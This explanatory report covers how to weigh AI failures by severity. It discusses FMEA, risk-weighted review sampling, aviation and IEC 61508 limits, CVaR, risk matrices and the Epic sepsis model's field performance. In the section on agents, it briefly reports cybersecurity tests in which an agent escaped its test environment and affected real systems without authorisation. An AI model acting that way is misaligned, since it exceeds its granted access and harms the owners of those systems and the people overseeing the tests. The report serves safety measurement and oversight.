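Some AI benchmarks choose severity weights in ways that have little to do with harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. These multipliers came from a search for values that keep the ranking of models stable, which doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Rabanser and colleagues use weights of 1:2:4. A system with ten mild failures would beat a system with one severe failure under the medical weights (10 against 24) but lose under the 1:2:4 weights (10 against 4). A developer who publishes a weighted score should therefore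 publish the weight at which the ranking changes.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Before a system has any record of failures, engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the aerospace and car industries have long relied on. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe how hospitals carry it out. A team from several professions maps a process step by step and lists what could go wrong at each step, along with its causes and effects. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

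For the hospital's letter summaries, a team might score a missing allergy 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 6 for detection, which multiply to 120. A date in the wrong format might score 2, 10 and 6, which also multiply to 120.

The method has a known fault: it multiplies ordinal scores, which rank failures but don't measure the distance between them, so the product makes no mathematical sense. In the study by Shebl and colleagues, a probability score of 8 meant once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. Moving from 8 to 9 raises the risk priority number by only an eighth, although the failure has become eight or nine times as frequent. The scale from 1 to 1,000 also has only 120 possible values, and some of them, including the value 120, can arise from 24 different combinations of scores.

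The hospital can avoid this by replacing the scores with estimates in real units. If it expects a missing allergy once every two years and gives it a severity of 1,000, the expected loss is 500 a year. If it expects a wrong date once a week and gives it a severity of 1, the expected loss is 52 a year. The estimates may be poor, but new data can correct them, and their product is meaningful.

A formula can only rank the failures that a team has listed. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the kinds of failure behind 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports. The sample is small and hospital staff don't report every incident, but the teams should still have foreseen missed doses.

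Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding an "other" category for everything the analysts hadn't thought of, and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. Like the rule of three, this gives an upper limit on how often such failures occur, but not on how bad they might be.

### Monitoring severe failures more closely

Severity should also influence where an operator looks for failures. Say the advice line takes 200,000 calls a month and staff can review 1,000 of them. About 1% of calls are high-stakes, for example because the caller mentions chest pain. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 10 of these. If staff found no failures among the 10, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be

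1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If they reviewed 500 high-stakes calls and found no failures, it would be

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

The other calls would then get 500 reviews instead of 990. If those reviews found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double from 0.3% to 0.6%. If the failure rate were 2%, the margin of error would grow from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points, and the CUSUM alarm would take about a month instead of two weeks to detect a doubling. A new fault in ordinary calls could therefore affect many more people before anyone noticed.

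An even split between the two groups isn't arbitrary. To estimate the expected loss as precisely as possible, staff should divide the reviews in proportion to

share of calls × weight of a failure × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the failure rate in each group. If both groups have the same rate and a high-stakes failure counts 100 times as much, the ratio is 0.01 × 100 to 0.99 × 1, or almost exactly one to one. With a weight of only 10, the high-stakes calls would get about 92 of the 1,000 reviews.

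Staff must undo the uneven sampling when they report an overall rate. If they find 10 failures in 500 high-stakes calls and 5 in 500 others, the overall rate isn't 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%, but

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.01%

All this requires someone to recognise a high-stakes call before reviewing it. A caller having a heart attack may mention only indigestion, so reviewing ordinary calls can also reveal high-stakes ones that were sorted wrongly.

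Operators can go further and sample each case according to its predicted risk. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines such predictions with fixed groups to limit the effect of poor predictions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies a similar idea to online content that breaks a platform's rules. It weights each item by how often people see it, and steers reviewers towards items that are both widely seen and suspicious. In a simulation with realistic sample sizes, this gave clearly narrower confidence intervals than uniform sampling.

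Reviewing an answer wastes time if the review can't fix the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares two ways of ranking answers for review. One uses only the risk of error, while the other also considers the likely impact and whether a review can help. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, both rankings left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But on a measure that reflects what review can achieve, where lower is better, the second ranking scored 0.72 and the first scored 0.88.

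Alarm thresholds involve a similar trade-off. Suppose the hospital tracks missing diagnoses and wrong appointment dates in its 1,000 daily summaries, each with a baseline rate of 2%, and nurses check 100 summaries a day. Lowering the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 3 would detect a doubled rate about 2.4 days sooner, preventing about 48 errors, but would also cause about 13 more false alarms a year.

If each error rate doubles once a year and investigating a false alarm is as bad as 20 wrong dates, the extra false alarms from the lower threshold are as bad as 260 wrong dates. The lower threshold prevents only 48 wrong dates, so it isn't worth using for that error. It also prevents 48 missing diagnoses, and if each of those is 50 times as bad as a wrong date, they are equivalent to 2,400 wrong dates and the lower threshold is clearly worth using.

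The hospital can use the same weights to decide how quickly to respond. A fault that causes two missing diagnoses a day does as much harm as 100 wrong dates, so it should be dealt with before a fault that causes 40 wrong dates a day. The hospital might stop using the summaries for diagnoses within the hour but wait until the next planned update to fix the dates.

### Applying these methods to AI agents

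An agent can do harm while completing its task correctly, for example by reading files it had no permission to open. Pan and colleagues therefore apply FMEA to the whole course of an agent's work. They sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which the agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it.

One incident can involve all four. In some cybersecurity tests, an agent found a way out of the test environment, continued past the boundary and affected real systems without authorisation. This also exposed weak oversight of the tests.

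| Failure | Level | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Component | Errors on repeated test cases | Monitoring, targeted retesting |
| Corrupted or outdated memory | Loop | The agent reuses old or unsupported claims | Filters, deletion of old entries |
| Unsafe action | Loop and conduct | Attempts to delete data or use credentials | Minimal permissions, independent check, rollback |
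| Facts lost between agents | Network | Important facts missing after a handover | Structured handovers, quotations from the source |

Pan and colleagues do not score severity or probability in this analysis, so they avoid multiplying ordinal scores. An operator still has to decide which failures to address first. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes ranking failures by severity, probability and exposure, with categories based on a US military safety standard. A person reviews every failure in the top two severity levels, even if its probability score is low.

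Like Rabanser and colleagues, Pan and colleagues measure an agent's risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. The severity of faulty reasoning depends on what the agent does as a result. The same mistaken assumption might lead it to spoil a draft email or send money to the wrong account. Pan and colleagues also want the response to rise with severity, from extra logging, to pausing the agent and asking a person to confirm, to blocking the action or isolating the system. An operator can judge these controls by the number of severe actions they miss and the share of unsafe actions they stop before those actions affect anything outside the system.

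Pan and colleagues warn that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. This makes the average severity hard to estimate. Suppose that, of 1,000 failures, 990 have a severity of 1, nine have a severity of 100 and one has a severity of 10,000. The average is about 11.9. A reviewer who examines 200 of them at random has an 80% chance of missing the worst one, and would then probably estimate an average of about 2.

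The probability of a violation is also hard to estimate, because public records of agents' failures, such as complaints, rarely show how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues call for field records that link each failure to its severity and to the amount of use, such as the number of tasks, hours of work or tool calls. Until operators have such records, they can use severity to decide which actions to restrict, but they can't calculate an agent's expected loss with much confidence.

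## Two alternatives to weighting: fixed limits and unweighted rates

Expected loss lets an operator trade one kind of failure against another. Some engineers object that fewer failures of other kinds should never justify a higher risk of catastrophe, so they set a fixed limit on the worst failures. Other critics distrust the weights and would rather publish unweighted failure rates.

### Why small successes should not pay for a catastrophe

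Suppose an online pharmacy tests two chatbots on the same 10,000 questions. Chatbot C gives 1,000 customers a wrong delivery date, a failure with a severity of 1. Chatbot D makes a single mistake, but it tells a customer to take a dangerous dose, which has a severity of 1,000. Their expected losses per question are

C: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

D: 1 × 1,000/10,000 = 0.1

The two chatbots have the same expected loss, and one more wrong date would make chatbot C worse by that measure.

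Supporters of fixed limits find this trade-off absurd. A thousand people who wait an extra day for a parcel each suffer very little, and none suffers anything like a poisoning. Raising the weight doesn't answer the objection, because if a dangerous dose counts as 100,000 wrong dates, that many wrong dates will still offset it. With a fixed limit, the pharmacy would reject any chatbot that gives dangerous advice more than, say, once in a million questions, however good it is at delivery dates. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, and they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

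### Severity classes in aviation

Aviation has the best-known limits of this kind. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises manufacturers to classify each possible failure condition by its effects. The class determines the maximum probability allowed for that condition.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
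| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

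There is no limit on the rate of failures that don't affect safety. Nobody adds the rates for different severity classes together, so a manufacturer can't use a low rate of minor failures to excuse a high rate of catastrophic ones.

Besides setting numerical limits, the FAA requires manufacturers to show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe. A calculated rate below one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For the two worst classes, the agency may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit.

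### Safety integrity levels

Factories and power plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. As Redmill explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, engineers estimate how often a hazard would occur without protection and decide how often they could tolerate it. The gap between the two rates determines how reliable the protection must be, which the standard expresses as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

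| SIL | Needed at most once a year: probability of failure each time | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

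If a chemical reactor overheats once a year and its owner will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years, the automatic shutdown may fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which puts it at SIL 3. That level applies to this shutdown in this plant, so the same equipment might need a different level elsewhere. The level also covers only the dangers the engineers thought of. Redmill gives the example of a nightclub fire alarm, which can hurt people by staying silent but also by going off for no reason and causing a stampede.

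Redmill says that developers use the level to decide how rigorous their methods should be, because testing can't show in any practical time that software meets its level. But Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, argues that there is no technical basis for linking the recommended methods to the target failure rates. In one project that followed the methods for SIL 1, developers found 800 faults in 200,000 lines of code, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at the start of operational testing, and predicted that dangerous failures would occur, at worst, every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is encouraging but much too short a time to show that it met the target.

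### Conditional value at risk

An operator can also limit the average harm in the worst cases, without sorting failures into classes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define the 99% value at risk as the smallest amount that losses have a 99% chance of not exceeding. The 99% CVaR is the average of the losses beyond that amount. They assumed at first that losses vary smoothly, then extended the definition to finite samples in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). For the pharmacy's 10,000 questions, the 99% CVaR is the average severity of the worst 100 answers.

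| CVaR level | Answers in the average | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Worst 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | Worst 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 99.99% | Worst 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

At 99%, CVaR distinguishes between the two chatbots, which expected loss could not do. Plain value at risk would rank them in the wrong order, with 1 for chatbot C and 0 for chatbot D, because it ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off.

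At 90% the chatbots are level again. The worst 1,000 answers include every failure of either chatbot, so CVaR is just the expected loss divided by 0.1. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that CVaR moves exactly with the mean whenever failures are rarer than the chosen tail. An operator worried about very rare failures therefore has to choose a very small tail, which leaves few cases to average. To reduce the amount of testing needed, Bourigault and colleagues test individual steps of a process, especially those that most affect the worst outcomes, instead of running the whole process each time. When language models reviewed financial answers in six steps, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate was 2.4 to 3.4 times smaller with this method than with full runs.

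In practice, CVaR may add little to an average. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models, had three models (two of them also among the 11) score the harm in each answer, and calculated each model's 95% CVaR. They propose excluding any model whose CVaR is above a chosen limit. They say that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their main results include no such pair. Ranking the models by CVaR or by average harm gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places. A CVaR limit of 5 would admit the same six models as a limit of 1 on average harm. The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, and Abhishek and colleagues couldn't reliably separate some neighbouring models.

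### Problems with fixed limits

A limit has to come from somewhere. According to the FAA, the figure of one in a billion goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. To avoid having to add up every hazard, they later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

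(1/10,000,000)/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA's limit for each catastrophic failure condition rests on an old accident rate, a rough percentage and a round number of assumed conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the total risk that the regulators intended. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under the whole approach have had acceptable safety records, but a company with a new medical chatbot has no such record to justify a limit.

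The limits also imply weights. If a failure condition at its limit does the same expected harm in every class, a catastrophic failure counts as much as 100 hazardous ones, 10,000 major ones or a million minor ones. The regulators never had to state these ratios, but supporters of weighting would say that the regulators made much the same judgement when they set the limits.

A fixed limit gives a developer no reason to improve a system that already meets it. It also passes a chatbot that gives dangerous advice 0.99 times in a million questions and fails one that does so 1.01 times, though customers would never notice the difference. British law deals with the lack of incentive by requiring companies to reduce even tolerable risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". But deciding what is practicable means comparing the cost of a further improvement with the harm it would prevent,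 the kind of comparison a fixed limit was supposed to avoid. Redmill adds that engineers can't settle what is practicable until they design the system, and by then they have already chosen its SIL.

A limit doesn't help the pharmacy choose between two chatbots that both pass. The pharmacy could then pick the one with the lower expected loss, and many supporters of weighting would accept that combination. They would be less willing to accept a limit that rules out an improvement. If the pharmacy's staff give dangerous advice five times in a million questions and a chatbot does so twice, a limit of one in a million keeps the staff answering, which leads to three more dangerous answers per million than using the chatbot. The pharmacy could reasonably say that the staff should meet the limit too, but someone has to answer the questions until they do.

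Strict limits are also hard to verify. By the rule of three, an operator needs 30,000 cases without a failure to show that a system meets a limit of one failure in 10,000. A system that fails once in 20,000 cases, half as often as the limit allows, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

### The case for unweighted rates

People who prefer unweighted rates point out that severity depends on the setting. A transcription program that writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen" does little harm in the minutes of a meeting but a great deal in a prescription. The developer may not know how each customer will use the program, so any weight it chooses will be wrong for some of them, but it can still count the words the program gets wrong.

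Weights also turn value judgements into numbers that look technical. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes a 2018 formula that Austria's employment service used to estimate people's chances of finding work. Its weights came from historical data, and it gave women lower chances than men. Those weights were predictions rather than ratings of harm, but the public could see and dispute them. Readers can't do this when a company publishes a weighted safety score without its weights.

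A developer may also have a financial reason to rate a failure as less severe. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, engineers score each hazard on its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it. Krisper points out that there is no clear boundary between the exposure level for situations that arise "a few times a year for most drivers" and the next level, for those that arise once a month or more for an average driver. Moving a borderline case down a level can lower the required safety class from D to C, which he says halves the development effort.

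Rare failures also make test results noisy. If chatbot D's true rate is one dangerous answer in 10,000 and the pharmacy repeats its test with new questions, chatbot D will make no dangerous mistakes in 37% of tests and look perfect. In 26% of tests it will make two or more and look at least twice as harmful as before. Chatbot C's total would nearly always be between 940 and 1,060.

The same thing happens when a system makes both kinds of mistake. Suppose the hospital's summaries contain 200 minor failures with a weight of 1 and 4 severe ones with a weight of 100. The plain count is 204 and the weighted total is 600. Their standard errors are approximately

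plain: √204 ≈ 14, or 7% of the count

weighted: √(200 × 1² + 4 × 100²) ≈ 200, or 33% of the total

The hospital would need about 23 times as many cases to know the weighted total as precisely as the plain count.

### How risk matrices can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations weight failures with a risk matrix, a table that gives a priority such as low, medium or high to each combination of frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It puts very different risks in the same cell and sometimes ranks a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people can also place the same hazard in different cells. Cox concluded that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless",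 because its users would do better choosing at random.

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show why. Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. A hazard is a low risk if neither is high and a medium risk if one is. Now suppose that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, so that worse hazards are rarer:

frequency 0.40 × severity 0.35 = 0.14, low risk

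frequency 0.65 × severity 0.10 = 0.065, medium risk

The "low" risk is more than twice as large as the "medium" one. Every medium risk on this line has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has a product of at least 0.125, so anyone who deals with medium risks before low ones will always start with the smaller risk.

Krisper repeats a more practical example from Cox, based on a US military standard. The standard gives medium priority to a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour and high priority to a leak of 10 pounds once a week, but the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Some organisations add to the problem by colouring the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells are less risky than some yellow ones. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, reports that most of the papers examined in one review had this inconsistency.

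It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The rarer infections were generally more severe, as in Cox's example, and the researchers expect this pattern to be common because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst hazards. The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, although its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Wrong rankings appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. They recommend using matrices only to inform decisions.

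Cox's criticism is strong evidence against crude categories, but not against weighting itself. The matrix in the fuel example is wrong because it gives a worse answer than multiplying frequency by severity, which is also a form of weighting. Krisper therefore wants analysts to replace matrices with estimates in real units and to state how uncertain those estimates are. Fixed limits are open to some of the same criticism, since aviation's catastrophic class treats a failure that kills two people the same as one that kills 300.

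### Why an unweighted rate is also a choice of weights

Those who favour weighting reply that a total failure rate still involves a value judgement, because it gives every failure a weight of 1. By that measure, chatbot D, with one failure, is 1,000 times better than chatbot C. Deciding what to count also involves judging severity. If the hospital ignores spelling mistakes in its summaries, it gives them a weight of zero.

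The argument from noise has a similar weakness. The plain count of 204 failures is precise mainly because the four severe ones barely affect it. If those doubled to eight, the count would rise only to 208, a change too small to notice, while the weighted total would rise from 600 to 1,000. The hospital couldn't be sure from eight severe failures that the system had become worse, but it would have a reason to investigate.

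Unweighted rates are easier to defend when the developer reports each kind of failure separately, because readers then don't have to judge the system by the total alone. If the developer publishes only the total, readers can't account for severity.

### Publishing counts for each severity class

A compromise is to publish the number of failures in each severity class and let users apply their own weights and limits. Suppose two suppliers each test their summary software on 10,000 letters, with the same mix of patients and the same definitions.

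| Class | Definition | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No effect on treatment | 240 | 90 |
| Moderate | Could delay treatment or lead to a needless test | 30 | 50 |
| Severe | Could cause lasting injury or death | 1 | 4 |

Supplier Y has the lower failure rate, 1.44% against supplier X's 2.71%. A hospital that weights the classes 1:10:100 gets a total of 640 for supplier X and 990 for supplier Y, so it prefers supplier X. In another hospital, specialists also read every original letter and would catch most of the serious mistakes. That hospital might use weights of 1:2:5, which give 305 for supplier X and 210 for supplier Y, so it would prefer supplier Y. Both hospitals can make a sensible choice from the same table without accepting a supplier's view of how much harm a mistake would do.

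A third hospital might want to be 95% confident that severe failures occur no more than five times in 10,000 letters. Both suppliers' observed rates are within that limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 4.7 for supplier X and 9.2 for supplier Y, so only supplier X passes. The hospital can calculate these bounds only because the suppliers published the number of failures and the number of letters, since a percentage alone wouldn't be enough.

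An average severity, such as the one Rabanser and colleagues report, wouldn't be enough either. With their weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity, an average of 0.5 could mean six medium violations, or two high ones and four low ones. A user who thinks high-severity violations should count for much more can't tell from the average which of these occurred.

The table still leaves much to judgement. Someone has to choose the number of classes, draw the boundaries and decide what counts as a failure. A supplier that can't adjust the weights can still move an awkward case from "severe" to "moderate", so it should publish its definitions with examples and have someone independent sort the borderline cases. Failures within each class will also differ considerably in severity, and one that is severe in a children's ward may be moderate elsewhere. With one severe failure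 against four, a hospital can't be confident that supplier X's software is safer in that respect, because two equally good systems would split five severe failures at least that unevenly about three times in eight.

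## Whether results obtained before release hold in use

A hospital that chooses supplier X because of a test on 10,000 letters expects the software to do about as well on its own letters. Outsiders can seldom check this, because few products have public results from both testing and use. The best-documented exception is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022, and hundreds of US hospitals use the model.

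### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, they measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

Much of this gap probably came from how Epic had defined sepsis rather than from changes after release. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. Like ambulance program A, the model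 had passed a test of the wrong requirement.

Dating sepsis from treatment also credits a program with detecting cases a doctor already suspects. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which version 1's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two Houston emergency departments, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

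### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic changed the method for version 2 and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. It reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when version 2 went live at each. The model scored every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

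| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Patients wrongly flagged per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | about 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | about 110 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | about 60 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | about 40 |

(The last column follows from the published rates.)

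People who trust testing before release can point to the AUC, which was just below Epic's range at one site, within it at another and above it at two. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site, as a buyer would have expected from Epic's own tests.

But a threshold that worked at one site did not necessarily work at another. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with the threshold set locally, staff in Michigan would have had four times as many wrongly flagged patients as staff at MetroHealth. The thresholds may differ partly because tuning in effect gave each site a slightly different model, so the same score need not mean the same thing at every site. Even if so, each hospital still has to find its threshold using its own patients.

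The 60% sensitivity also excludes some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases. A prediction is less useful for someone who arrives with sepsis, but a buyer who reads "60%" may not realise that the figure omits these patients.

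Because all four sites had tuned the model, Wong and colleagues could not determine how it performs without tuning. Alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the launch, which suggests the effect was small.

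Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running version 2 silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals for five and a half months, after training it on about 250,000 local visits. They measured an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits. At 60% sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 20%, the top of the range Epic had found (14% to 20%). They saw no drift, though the period was short. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an implicit expiry date.

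The same study shows how much an AUC depends on choices unrelated to the software. With the same scores and patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. It also depended on the mix of patients. The emergency department sent the patient home in 68% of the visits, and these patients are mostly easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Among admitted patients, the AUC was only 0.75. The AUC on a hospital's wards will therefore be lower than the published 0.89, even if nothing has changed since the test.

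### How the unit of measurement changes the verdict

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently at three hospitals near Boston. Over 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of them with sepsis, they measured an AUC of 0.86. This is good evidence for Epic, because it matches the company's own figures even though nobody had tuned the model for that health system. But when they evaluated each prediction instead of each hospitalisation, the AUC fell to 0.62.

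Suppose a patient develops sepsis on the third day in hospital. The model raises one alert on the first day, when nothing is wrong, and another two hours before the sepsis begins. An analyst who evaluates the model once per hospitalisation takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset, records one success and ignores the first alert. An analyst who evaluates each prediction separately checks whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and records one correct alert and one false alarm.

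Counting by hospitalisation also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. The analyst uses the highest score from each of their stays, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, compared with a median of nearly seven days for patients with sepsis. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, the researchers found 6 false alerts for every true one when counting by hospitalisation and 24 when counting by prediction.

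Staff often mute an alert for some hours after dismissing it, so an early false alarm can silence a later correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because muting also removes correct repeats of an alert that staff have already seen.

The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is unusually large. At Mass General Brigham, changing the unit of analysis lowered the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.84, and at the four health systems the per-prediction AUCs were 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. The lack of tuning may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. High scores and sepsis are both more common early in a stay, so pooling all the hours raises the AUC. Comparing patients at the same hour removes this effect.

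The right unit depends on how a hospital uses the score. If it uses the score once per patient, to put people on a watch list, counting hospitalisations comes closer to what its staff will experience. If every high score interrupts a nurse, counting predictions does. A developer can therefore report an accurate figure before release and still mislead a buyer who uses the product in the other way.

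### Recalls of medical devices

Studies of recalls cover hundreds of products, but in much less detail than the sepsis studies cover one. In a recall, a maker removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules, and it usually does so voluntarily. If devices with little evidence behind them are recalled more often, that would suggest that thorough testing before release prevents some failures in use.

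In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. That timing is more consistent with faults that the makers' tests missed than with slow drift.

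The usual route to FDA clearance, called 510(k), makes such gaps possible because the maker has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, not that it works in a prospective trial (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries for 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Almost half of the summaries gave no study design, six reported a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes.

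The link between clinical evidence and recalls of AI-enabled medical devices is weaker than it appears. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
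| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Whether a device includes hardware makes a bigger difference to its recall risk than whether it has a study, and a scanner can break in ways that a program can't. Once the researchers adjusted for this and other factors, a typical device without a study had an estimated 4.9% chance of a recall within a year, compared with 3.7% for one with a study. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, but the method deliberately shrinks weak effects, so the true difference could be larger. They report a higher risk for devices with missing information, but the hazard ratio is 1.39 with a 95% range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

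Other confounders remain. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. These companies may rush their products, as the researchers suggest, or they may sell more units, which gives more people the chance to notice a fault. None of these studies measures how much each device was used.

Many recalls also have little to do with the accuracy of the AI. Lin and colleagues list 113 recalls, for reasons ranging from flipped images to a cracked probe handle and grease that caused marks on head scans. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, report that software design was the root cause of 42% of 162 recalls, but the FDA's categories don't separate a wrong prediction from an ordinary bug. All of these studies start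 from the FDA's list of AI devices and count many of the same recalls, so their agreement adds little evidence. Together they give modest support to better testing, but they can't show how far a device's accuracy in use fell short of its test result.

### Coding agents and engineering tasks

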